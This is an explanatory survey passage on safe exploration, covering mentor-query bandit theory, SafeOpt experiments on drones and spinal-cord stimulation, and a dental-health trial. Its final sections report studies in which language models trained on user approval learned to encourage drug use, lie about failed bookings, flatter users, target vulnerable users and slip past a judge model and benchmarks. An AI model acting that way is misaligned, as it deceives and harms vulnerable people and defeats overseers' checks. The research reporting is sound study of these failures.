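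With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, the wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. The expected number of catastrophes is 450,000/40,000 ≈ 11, and the chance of avoiding them all is about one in 77,000.

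### When the mentor's rule is learnable

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose instead that the mentor is a surgeon who operates on every spot above a certain size. If the surgeon operates on a 4 mm spot but not on a 2 mm one, the learner is uncertain only about the sizes in between, and each further question can narrow that range.

A standard measure of this complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the possible policies cover every combination of answers. It is 1 in the surgeon example, since no size threshold would make the surgeon operate on the smaller of two spots but not on the larger. In the impossibility proof, it equals the number of sections, which grows with T. Plaut and colleagues' positive result holds if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs don't concentrate too heavily on a few points.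 It also holds for arbitrary inputs if the policies have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

Their algorithm knows which policies the mentor might have and gives each a weight. Each round works like this:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
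3. Check whether the mentor has recommended this action for a very similar input.
4. If so, take the action. If not, ask the mentor, follow the answer and remember it.

The weights limit how often the learner departs from what the mentor would have done, and the similarity check limits how much each departure can add to the risk of catastrophe. If inputs have a single feature, there are a million rounds and L = 1, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm asks the mentor at random in one round in ten and uses old advice only if it was given for an input within 0.0001 of the current one. It departs from the mentor's policy about 100 times, so it adds about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the risk of catastrophe.

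With more features, similar inputs become rare, and the learner has to ask much more often:

| Features of the input | Questions in a million rounds | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 970,000 | 0.93 |

With ten features, the bound on added risk reaches 0.01 only after about 10⁴² rounds. Representations of text often have thousands of features, so for a language model this theorem shows what is possible in principle but provides no useful safety margin.

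### Actions with lasting effects

So far, the learner's actions have not affected later inputs, except that a catastrophe ends the run. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction and adds an ordinary reward. For instance, an assistant that deletes a customer database would face worse situations from then on. Regret now compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the learner. If the learner falls into a trap in the first round and the mentor doesn't, regret includes the reward the learner loses in every later round.

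The same kind of algorithm works here without modification. Each reward is between 0 and 1, so a learner that ends up in a worse situation than the mentor loses at most 1 per round. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total regret over T rounds is at most T + 1 times the bound on the risk the learner adds. If that bound is 0.01 over a million rounds, the regret is at most about 10,000. Subconstant regret for catastrophes therefore implies sublinear regret for reward. For inputs with one feature, their bounds for a million rounds are about 32,000 for both the regret and the number of questions, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

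Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem. Its weighting step also takes a lot of computation. They suggest that records of past decisions could replace many of the questions.

Two earlier proposals, Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), used Bayesian inference to decide when to ask a mentor. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each possible world and revises these probabilities as it learns. This works only if the true world is among the possibilities and the calculation is feasible. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy assumes a finite number of hypotheses and situations, so the learner could eventually ask about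 every situation. But Kosoy's learner can do better than its mentor. It approaches the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Plaut and colleagues' learner ignores its rewards, so it cannot improve on a mediocre mentor.

### Acting alone or abstaining

Developers may not be able to give every deployed system a mentor. Liaw and Plaut therefore studied a learner that works alone but can decline to act. In each round, it either *commits*, which means following a policy it already has, or *abstains*. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and no information. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward can fall by at most L for each unit of distance from the most familiar input.

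Their first theorem shows that a learner must check how unfamiliar an input is before it explores. Suppose L = 1 and the reward for committing is 1 minus the distance. The distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. A learner that always commits in the first round therefore has infinite expected regret from that round alone. The same happens if it commits with some fixed probability or waits for a fixed number of rounds first.

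The second theorem concerns inputs that are all far from familiar ones. Suppose a run lasts 10,000 rounds, every input is at distance 10,000, and there are two equally likely worlds. In the good world, committing always gives 1. In the bad world, the reward is again 1 minus the distance. As in the two-world proof, the learner can't tell the worlds apart until it commits. It loses 9,999 in the bad world if it ever commits, and misses 10,000 in the good world if it never does. Its expected regret is therefore at least about 5,000 either way, and generally grows in proportion to T.

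Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only near familiar inputs:

1. Draw a trusted region of radius ln T around the most familiar input and divide it into small cells.
2. Abstain whenever an input falls outside the region.
3. Inside the region, commit unless earlier results from the same cell already show that committing is harmful there.
4. Once the results show this, abstain in that cell for the rest of the run.

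The regret is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, because the region grows with T and eventually covers nearly all of them. But the region grows slowly. With one feature, the main term of the bound is T^(2/3) · (ln T)², which is larger than T until about 25 million rounds. A learner that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so until then the bound doesn't guarantee better performance than always abstaining.

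The algorithm also doesn't meet a hard constraint. It commits in a new cell before it has any results from that cell, so it can only find out which cells are harmful by making mistakes. With L = 1 and a million rounds, the radius is 13.8, and a single mistake can lose almost 14 times the most the learner can gain in a round. Liaw and Plaut treat such losses as bad but not catastrophic because later rewards can make up for them. They acknowledge that, in their model, this is true of any loss if T is large enough, but serving more users doesn't make a death more acceptable.

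A developer who needs a hard constraint could shrink the trusted region instead. If the reward at the most familiar input is at least 0.5 and L = 1, committing is certain to be harmless within a distance of 0.5 of that input. This region is again the pessimistic set, and the learner can't commit outside it unless it gets information some other way.

### Exploring in simulation or under review

One such way is to let the learner try harmful arms where they can't hurt anyone. *Online Learning 2*, which describes an idea from AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, divides learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the learner may pick catastrophic arms, because its choices take effect only in a simulation or go to human overseers for evaluation. In the deployment phase, it must use one arm that almost never causes a catastrophe.

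Random testing is too slow if catastrophes are rare. If an arm is catastrophic on one input in a million, developers would need about three million random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Taylor proposes testing on inputs that are likely to cause a catastrophe. The learner starts with a guess about where the dangerous inputs are. This guess must contain "a grain of truth", meaning that it may underestimate the relative probability of a dangerous input by at most a known factor. The number of tests needed then depends on that factor instead of on how rare catastrophes are. If the factor is 100, each test has at least a 1% chance of exposing the arm, and 300 tests are enough for the same 95% chance.

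The guess has to contain a grain of truth for every arm, which the post describes as very difficult to arrange. If reviewers never think of a kind of harm, their tests may give it no weight. The separation between the phases also fails if a system can escape its simulation, because its failures during exploration are then no longer harmless. Similarly, human review protects people only if the reviewers recognise a harmful action and can stop it before it takes effect.

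### Constraints learned from a teacher

Reviewers can also teach the learner a rule that it applies later without them. In Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, a learner first picks arms in front of a teacher, who marks each choice as allowed or forbidden. A parent might do this for a film recommendation service. After this phase, the learner receives ordinary rewards from users but no further feedback about the rule. It scores each arm as

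σ × estimated reward + (1 − σ) × estimated acceptability

and plays the arm with the highest score. With σ = 0 it follows only the teacher, and with σ = 1 only the users.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this on film ratings and made up rules about which genres suit which age groups. A learner with σ = 0 made about 177 forbidden recommendations out of 50,000 after 5,000 randomly chosen teaching examples, and none after 100,000. A learner with σ = 0.5 made about 202 after 10,000 examples and 212 after 100,000. More teaching didn't help because a high enough reward can still outweigh the rule in the score, just as a popular harmful style can outweigh a penalty that is too small.

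A second test used records of patients on warfarin, a blood thinner that is hard to dose. Balakrishnan and colleagues added a rule that patients with two particular features must not get the drug. Even with σ = 0.25, the learner broke the rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 trials. A learner that received the rule explicitly and removed the forbidden arms never broke it. For a hard constraint, developers should therefore use what the teacher has taught as a filter rather than as one term in a score. The filter can still be wrong about cases unlike the teaching examples, and this learner cannot ask about them later.

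The learner learned the rule better from examples chosen at random than from examples chosen by Thompson sampling. With 100,000 examples and σ = 0, the learner trained with Thompson sampling still made 489 forbidden recommendations. Thompson sampling probably did worse because it concentrates on arms that already look acceptable, so it gathers few examples of forbidden ones.

### When the mentor errs, answers late or costs too much

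Mentor algorithms are guaranteed only to be nearly as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, they have a 37% chance of avoiding one for a million rounds. A learner that adds 0.01 to the total risk has a 36% chance, and its regret is excellent. If the mentor doesn't recognise some kind of harm, the learner copies the mistake and its regret doesn't increase. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

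Late answers undermine the proof more directly. In ordinary online learning, the learner can act first and find out the right answer later, for example when staff review the day's conversations every evening. The catastrophe proofs require the answer before the learner acts on an unfamiliar input, so a learner with a slow mentor needs a safe way to wait. An assistant can usually hold back a reply or a payment, but a car in traffic can't simply pause. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies learners whose available experts change over time, and notes that earlier models usually treat abstention as a question to an outside oracle or as a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty may be realistic when a refund is delayed, but hardly when a user needs urgent medical help.

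People would also need about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, to answer the 100,000 questions in the one-feature example at five minutes each. Another AI system could save this time by answering instead, but safety would then be defined by that system's answers, including the wrong ones.

*MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of the expert in its rule for when to ask. The learner picks an arm optimistically, as UCB does, then calculates the gap between the highest and lowest average reward that the arm could plausibly have. If the gap is at least a threshold Δ, the expert chooses instead. When the confidence intervals hold, the learner never acts alone on an arm whose average reward is more than Δ below the best. The upper bound on the number of questions grows only logarithmically with T, but it quadruples when Δ is halved.

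Each question carries a penalty c if the expert sometimes chooses badly, charges a fee or annoys users by interrupting them. The threshold that minimizes Su and colleagues' regret bound rises with c, so a learner with a worse or more expensive expert should ask less often and take larger risks alone. With six features and a million rounds, the resulting bound matches that of an ordinary UCB algorithm only if c is at most about 0.006, ignoring constants and logarithms. This trade-off makes sense if the only loss is reward, but safety has to determine the threshold if an arm could cause a catastrophe. If that threshold requires too many questions, the developer should restrict what the system does.

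Su and colleagues tested three versions of the algorithm with simulated experts, over about 300 rounds per run. In the first version, the expert chose an action. In the second, the learner could also see that action's reward, and in the third, the expert estimated the reward of every action. On artificial data, the expert in the first two versions was unreliable. If one of the three actions had a reward of 1 and the others 0, this expert would have picked the best one only 58% of the time. Both versions earned less in total than the UCB algorithm, mainly because of the expert's bad choices. But when the algorithm acted without the expert, its average reward never became very low or negative in either version, whereas UCB's did.

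The results were better on data about heart disease, medical images and robots picking up food, where the first two versions matched or beat UCB. But on the two medical datasets, the simulated expert always gave the correct answer. Performance also fluctuated for a while after the learner stopped asking for help.

In all these tests, "safe" meant a limit on lost reward. If the reward is user approval and users prefer the harmful style, the learner soon becomes confident of this, stops asking for help and uses that style.

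## Experiments on machines and patients

Researchers have used safe exploration to tune drones, battery charging and the electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, in several cases without violating any safety constraint. The learner usually adjusts only a few numbers, and small changes in them usually have small effects. Most of these experiments replace the confidence bounds from the proofs with rules of thumb, so the proofs no longer guarantee safety.

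### How SafeOpt chooses its next trial

The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It looks for the setting with the best performance, but must never try one whose average performance is below a safety threshold h. It predicts how untried settings will perform with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assumes similar settings perform similarly. For each setting, the model gives a predicted performance μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near settings SafeOpt has already tried and larger elsewhere.

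Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe each round as follows:

1. For every setting, compute a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ. The number β determines how cautious the learner is.
2. Use the lower bounds to find the settings that are safe even in the worst case (the pessimistic set). SafeOpt assumes that performance changes by at most L per unit of distance, so it can also include neighbours of settings it has already tried.
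3. Within this set, find the settings that might be the best and those that might show further settings to be safe.
4. Try the most uncertain of them and update the model.

The learner moves outwards step by step from its safe starting point, as on the bluntness dial, so it can't cross a wide band of harmful settings to reach safe ones on the other side.

### Drones and other machines

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) ran the first test on a real robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two numbers that determined how strongly the controller of a small four-rotor drone reacted to the drone's speed and to its distance from a target. In each trial, the drone had to move one metre, and the researchers scored its flight over five seconds. The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations of the two numbers, and they deliberately included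 some that would certainly cause a crash.

The algorithm started with a stable but poor combination. In 30 flights, the drone's performance never fell below the safety threshold, and the algorithm found a combination that made the drone move quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same kind of model without the safety restriction, would have started with the combination whose predicted performance was most uncertain, which makes the drone unstable.

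This was a single run, and it used a constant β of 2 instead of the value from the proof. Berkenkamp and colleagues also left out the limit L and relied on the model's lower bounds alone, because L would have been one more number to tune.

A later variant called GoSafe adds a backup controller that can take over during a trial. The learner can then test a setting it cannot prove safe and stop the test if the robot gets close to a dangerous state. This lets it find safe settings beyond a harmful region. Its successor, GoSafeOpt, extends the method to robots with more settings, such as robot arms. A developer might similarly interrupt an AI agent during a long series of tool calls, but a backup cannot undo the effect of a message that a user has already read.

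Some researchers accept violations in exchange for faster learning. *Safe Learning-Based Optimization of Model Predictive Control* (2024) uses safe exploration to charge a battery quickly within voltage and temperature limits. With β = 1, the algorithm broke the limits in 6 of 40 trials, compared with 16 of 40 for an unconstrained algorithm. All six violations were of the voltage limit. By the study's standard, which allowed a violation rate of up to 32%, this was a success. That is reasonable if a violation only wears out the battery a little faster, but not if it could start a fire.

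Safe exploration is still uncommon even in robotics. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 studies that tuned real hardware. Only 16 used safe exploration, while 57 used basic Bayesian optimization with no extensions. Stenger and colleagues conclude that the available methods are more advanced than those in use outside laboratory demonstrations.

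### Spinal-cord stimulation

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of StageOpt, a successor to SafeOpt, on a patient receiving electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. This stimulation can help people with severe injuries regain some movement, but a bad pattern can be painful or set back their rehabilitation. StageOpt first enlarges the safe set as far as it can and then looks for the best setting inside it, so researchers can ask the patient only about comfort at first and measure the benefit later.

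One patient paralyzed in all four limbs took part in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. StageOpt chose the stimulation pattern on a 32-electrode device, and the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths separately. StageOpt never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, its patterns worked better than the best one the physicians had chosen.

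The lack of violations is encouraging, but it comes from one patient. If the trials were independent, 564 without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 190 for this patient, and they are very weak evidence of how often the method would fail in others. The comparison with the physicians is also uncertain. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes the patient's response to stimulation stays the same. If the patient's grip improved over the ten weeks, later patterns would have looked better for that reason alone.

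A later experiment relied more heavily on clinical knowledge. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), a patient first received 132 trials with ordinary therapy settings. The algorithm then chose 441 of the next 504 trials, and a therapist chose the other 63. Each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds. Therapists supervised every trial, and the researchers limited the number of active electrodes to keep the configurations clinically sensible. These precautions protected the patient even if the model was wrong, so a good safety record would not show that the algorithm was safe on its own.

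### Rules of thumb instead of proved bounds

SafeOpt's proof requires a particular value of β. In a common version it is

β = B + R · √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R describes the size of the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that the trials so far could give about the unknown function. B is an upper limit on the function's *norm*, which is larger when performance varies more strongly or rapidly from one setting to the next. If the norm is 10, β must therefore be more than 10.

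According to Stenger and colleagues, most applications set β to 2 or 3. A normally distributed quantity is within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, so a value of 2 gives about 95% confidence for one setting in one round. SafeOpt needs every bound to hold for every setting in every round, because it looks for settings just inside the limit and a single wrong bound can lead it to a harmful one.

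Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences in simulations, generating 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drawing 10,000 datasets from each. With β = 2, the true function went outside its supposed bounds in 27% of cases on average. This rate varied greatly between functions, and someone working with an unknown function can't tell whether its rate is high.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, always from a safe start:

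| How the learner set β | Runs with at least one violation |
|---|---|
| Constant value of 2 | 2,862 |
| Proved formula, with the norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Proved formula, with the correct norm | 0 |

The proved formula used δ = 0.01, which allows about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. There were no failures when the norm was right, but 13 times the permitted number when it was too low. About 71% of the runs with β = 2 finished without a violation, so a single run without one, such as the drone's, does not show that a rule of thumb is safe.

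Real machines have had the same problem. Stenger and colleagues cite an autonomous racing project that reported safety violations caused by wrong assumptions about the model's parameters. They still think a constant β can produce usefully cautious behaviour, which may be enough for a robot that can survive a fall. Engineers can also adjust β after a few failures. But in a medical trial, each failure could injure somebody, so the hard constraint has to hold from the start.

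Using the proved formula does not solve the problem, because it requires the norm of an unknown function, which nobody knows how to work out from ordinary engineering knowledge. A deliberately high guess can make the bounds so wide that the learner never explores beyond its initial safe set. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice if that safety depends on a bound on the norm.

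### Attempts to restore the guarantee

Fiedler and colleagues' solution, LoSBO, removes the Gaussian process from the safety check. The check needs only a limit L on how fast performance can change and a limit E on measurement error. If a trial gives a reading y and the safety threshold is h, every setting within a distance of (y − E − h)/L is safe. With a reading of 0.9, an error of at most 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 and L = 2, that distance is 0.15. The Gaussian process still helps to choose among the safe settings, but a mistake in it can no longer cause a violation.

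If both limits are right, the guarantee holds with certainty, with no failure probability δ. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can judge such limits much better than they can judge a norm, for example from physical knowledge or accurate simulations. Stenger and colleagues mention one application, to the steering control of a car.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L is about as hard to know as the norm. They also show how abruptly performance can change at the edge of safety, using the example of a machine whose distance from its target is multiplied by a fixed factor at every step. After 100,000 steps, a factor of 0.9999 shrinks the distance to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, while a factor of 1.0001 makes it about 22,000 times as large. To cover this jump, L would have to be so high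 that the learner could hardly explore.

Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm from the data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the results so far and uses one of their highest norms as its limit. It repeats this after each trial, so the limit can fall as data accumulate. It also estimates separate limits for small regions around the settings it has tried, since the most abrupt changes probably lie in unsafe regions it will never enter.

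The estimate of the norm was too low for two of 200 artificial test functions. The algorithm then tuned six simulated machines without a violation. SafeOpt, when given too low a guess for the norm, repeatedly broke the safety limit and crashed a simulated lunar lander. Tokmak and colleagues also tuned two settings of a real pendulum's controller. All 30 trials were safe, and the controller improved considerably.

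With the values Tokmak and colleagues used, the new guarantee gives a probability of only about 89% that a run will be safe. It also assumes that the unknown function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions, which nobody can check beforehand. The method therefore replaces a guess about one number with an assumption about which kinds of function are likely, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to prior knowledge about the function.

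*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the bounds to more kinds of measurement noise, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) derives new bounds for a similar algorithm. Both methods still need the user to supply a safe starting point.

### Testing a new policy on old records

Unlike a drone, a search engine or recommendation service already has records of how users reacted to its existing system. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman et al., 2020) uses such records to decide when a new policy may replace the old one. Its algorithm keeps the existing system running at first and trains a new policy on the records. It then estimates how well the new policy would have done, and switches to it only when the estimate shows with high confidence that the new policy is at least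 as good as the old one.

Suppose the old system shows ranking A to 90% of users and ranking B to 10%. Among the first 1,000 users, 50% of those who saw A clicked on a result, compared with 60% of those who saw B. The old system's click rate is therefore 51%. A new policy that showed B to 80% of users would have an estimated rate of 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 60% = 58%. But only 100 people have seen B, and if the developers allow for two standard errors, the true rate could be as low as 50%. That is below the old system's rate, so they don't switch yet. If the percentages stay the same for 10,000 users, the lower limit rises to about 55%, and the developers can switch to the new policy.

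After the switch, the new policy collects its own records and can explore rankings that the old system rarely showed. Experiments on text classification and document retrieval supported the claim that the algorithm can improve on the existing system without ever doing worse.

This rule protects average performance, as a conservative bandit does. If ranking B contained popular but dangerous medical advice, the advice's high click rate would speed up the switch to B. Records also provide no direct evidence about actions the old system never took, so the developers could calculate the new policy's rate only because one user in ten had already seen B.

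*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) combines SafeOpt with a fallback to the standard of care, the treatment that patients would normally receive. In tests that included film ratings, the algorithm kept violations below a permitted rate, which ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded. When the researchers raised the tolerance, the algorithm used the fallback less often and found better options. The permitted rate was above zero, so this is again an average constraint.

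### Choosing prompts in a dental-health trial

In the Oralytics trial, a bandit algorithm chose when to send messages to people at risk of dental disease. Participants received an electric toothbrush with sensors and an app. Under the design described in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the algorithm would decide twice a day, before the morning and evening brushing times, whether to send a message. The messages offered participants feedback on earlier brushing, information about dental care, or the chance to win a gift for themselves or a charity.

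*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes a form of Thompson sampling that took each participant's circumstances into account. The algorithm learned during the trial and made decisions without waiting for a person. It could make up to 140 decisions for each of the 70 participants, or 9,800 in total.

When the researchers designed the algorithm, they had brushing data from 32 people in an earlier study, none of whom had received messages. In the terms of the two-world proof, they had records of arm A and none of arm B. They could still let the algorithm explore because they knew what the messages said, and the worst likely result was an annoying notification or a missed chance to encourage someone. An ordinary bandit algorithm was therefore a sensible choice, and no pessimistic set was necessary.

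The trial also limited the damage a software fault could do. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the team first ran a pilot with ten participants in spring 2023. The main trial began that autumn, with about five people joining every two weeks, so an early fault would have affected only a few. The team also developed an automatic system to monitor the algorithm. Regret bounds assume that the software works, but this trial also depended on toothbrush sensors, phones and a server.

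### From a few settings to open-ended actions

SafeOpt checks a grid of combinations of settings, which becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. With 100 values for each, two settings give the drone's 10,000 combinations, but eight give 10¹⁶. For a simulated walking robot with eight settings, Tokmak and colleagues had to use a much coarser grid, and SafeOpt barely explored, even with a dangerously low guess for the norm. Their own method, which uses a separate grid for each small region, improved the robot. In Stenger and colleagues' review, the vast majority of hardware studies tuned fewer than ten settings.

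The main obstacle for an assistant that writes its own replies is that there is no natural distance between replies to show how safe a change is, and faster computers would not remove it. A change as small as an extra zero in a dose can make a safe reply dangerous. A drone's settings do have a natural distance between them, and engineers have some idea of how far they can change a setting before the drone becomes unstable.

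The experimenters could also measure harm after each trial. Cameras recorded the drone's flight, and the spinal-cord patient could report pain immediately. An assistant that gives someone bad advice about a medicine may never receive information about the outcome, and neither SafeOpt nor LoSBO can enforce a safety limit without such measurements.

Developers can recreate the conditions of these experiments in part of a system. They could let the system learn how long its replies should be or how often it should send reminders, within a range they have tested. They could also let it choose among messages that people have checked, as in Oralytics. Neither approach would show that the system can safely experiment with replies or tool calls that it composes itself.

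## Laboratory experiments with language models trained on user feedback

In laboratory experiments, language models trained on feedback from users who reward harmful replies have learned to encourage drug use, lie about a failed booking and agree with extreme political views. The researchers used approval as the reward and did not measure harm. How far the harm spreads depends on what the model can detect about each user.

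### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. They trained it in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to go on drinking, gambling or stealing | Encourage it |
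| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree, even with extreme views |

They repeated four steps until approval stopped rising:

1. The model replies to 160 opening messages in each environment.
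2. A second language model plays the user and rates each conversation from 1 to 10.
3. The ten best conversations become good examples and the ten worst become bad ones, to imitate a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.
4. A training method called KTO makes the model more likely to write replies like the good examples and less likely to write replies like the bad ones.

This procedure has no regret bound. It updates the model in batches instead of after every reply, and it explores only through random variation in what the model writes, whereas UCB is designed to retry arms it has rarely tried. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few batches. It also appeared in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

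The simulated users limit what these results can show. Williams and colleagues instructed them to like certain replies, and some scenarios are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and people who follow the risky advice always have a good experience at first. The experiments show what happens when a model is trained on such feedback, but not how many real users would give it. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority would be enough.

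### Harm aimed at 2% of users

To test this, the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit, while the others preferred sound advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, which described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

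In one comparison, a model trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable received the same message with two different user profiles. The message came from a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and asked whether a small dose would help him get through his shifts. The model told him to take it when his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, but urged him to stay clean when it described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

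A contextual bandit algorithm is meant to do this, since the policy with the highest reward here assigns the harmful arm to vulnerable users and the careful arm to the rest. The difficulty is telling the two groups apart. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much approval from a vulnerable user as it loses from anyone else. It then raises expected approval only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. With 2% of users vulnerable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the algorithm needs a signal that is more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others, and the profiles provided one.

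The clue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In another version, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. They also removed the profiles and gave both groups identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

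Targeted harm is hard to find by checking averages. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. Standard tests may do even worse, because their questions don't contain the clues that trigger the behaviour. On published tests of toxicity and *sycophancy* (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them), the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training.

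### Safety training and a judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did not reduce the harmful behaviour by much, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the published tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the remedy worked.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but the trained model sometimes learned harmful behaviour that the judge missed. In the booking conversations, it stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The judge missed many of these cases even though it was shown the failed tool call and its instructions described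 hiding an error as deception.

In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge had accepted. A constrained bandit algorithm that used this judge as its cost signal would have the same problem.

### When the model cannot tell users apart

If a model can't tell which users want validation, it can please them only by becoming more agreeable towards everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested this by varying the share of simulated users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The models' training reward was the simulated user's emotional reaction. The researchers then showed the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In half of the posts, the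 forum's readers had decided that the writer was at fault.

The original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, told 34% of the writers at fault that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model also became more approving of writers who were not at fault, and it distinguished between the two groups at least as well as before, so training had lowered its standard for approval.

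Asking for honesty did almost nothing to limit the rise in approval of writers who were at fault. Their approval rate rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't. When Zhang and colleagues instead gave the model each user's goal during training, it told at least 96% of users seeking validation that they were right, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the other users.

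So hiding users' traits spreads the harm instead of removing it. In bandit terms, the learner lacks the context it needs to treat the two groups differently, so it chooses what works best on average. Developers can change that average by changing who gives the feedback. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers report the mix of users. The researchers also tried penalties for approving too readily, but the results varied from one training run to the next.

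### Other models and training methods

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of Williams and colleagues' scenarios with 11 models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were vulnerable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated vulnerable users than others, and compared this with its size:

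| Scenario | Rank correlation between model size and targeted harm |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapists but more harmful in the other two roles. Eshuijs and colleagues investigated why by changing the advice scenario step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist alone removed the link between size and greater harm. The link reversed only when they also stated explicitly that users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings but also to be better at noticing and exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

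The training method mattered too. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several replies to the same message and reinforces the better ones. A harmful reply that a model writes 1% of the time has an 80% chance of appearing in one of Williams and colleagues' batches of 160 conversations, but only a 5% chance of appearing among the five replies that GRPO compared. Safety training that makes harmful replies rare therefore makes them harder to learn. In the therapy scenario, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest safety-trained ones.

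This protection is hard to measure in advance. Three of the models showed no targeted harm at first, but one of them later became more harmful than two smaller models from the same family. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to the largest current models.

### A test with real users

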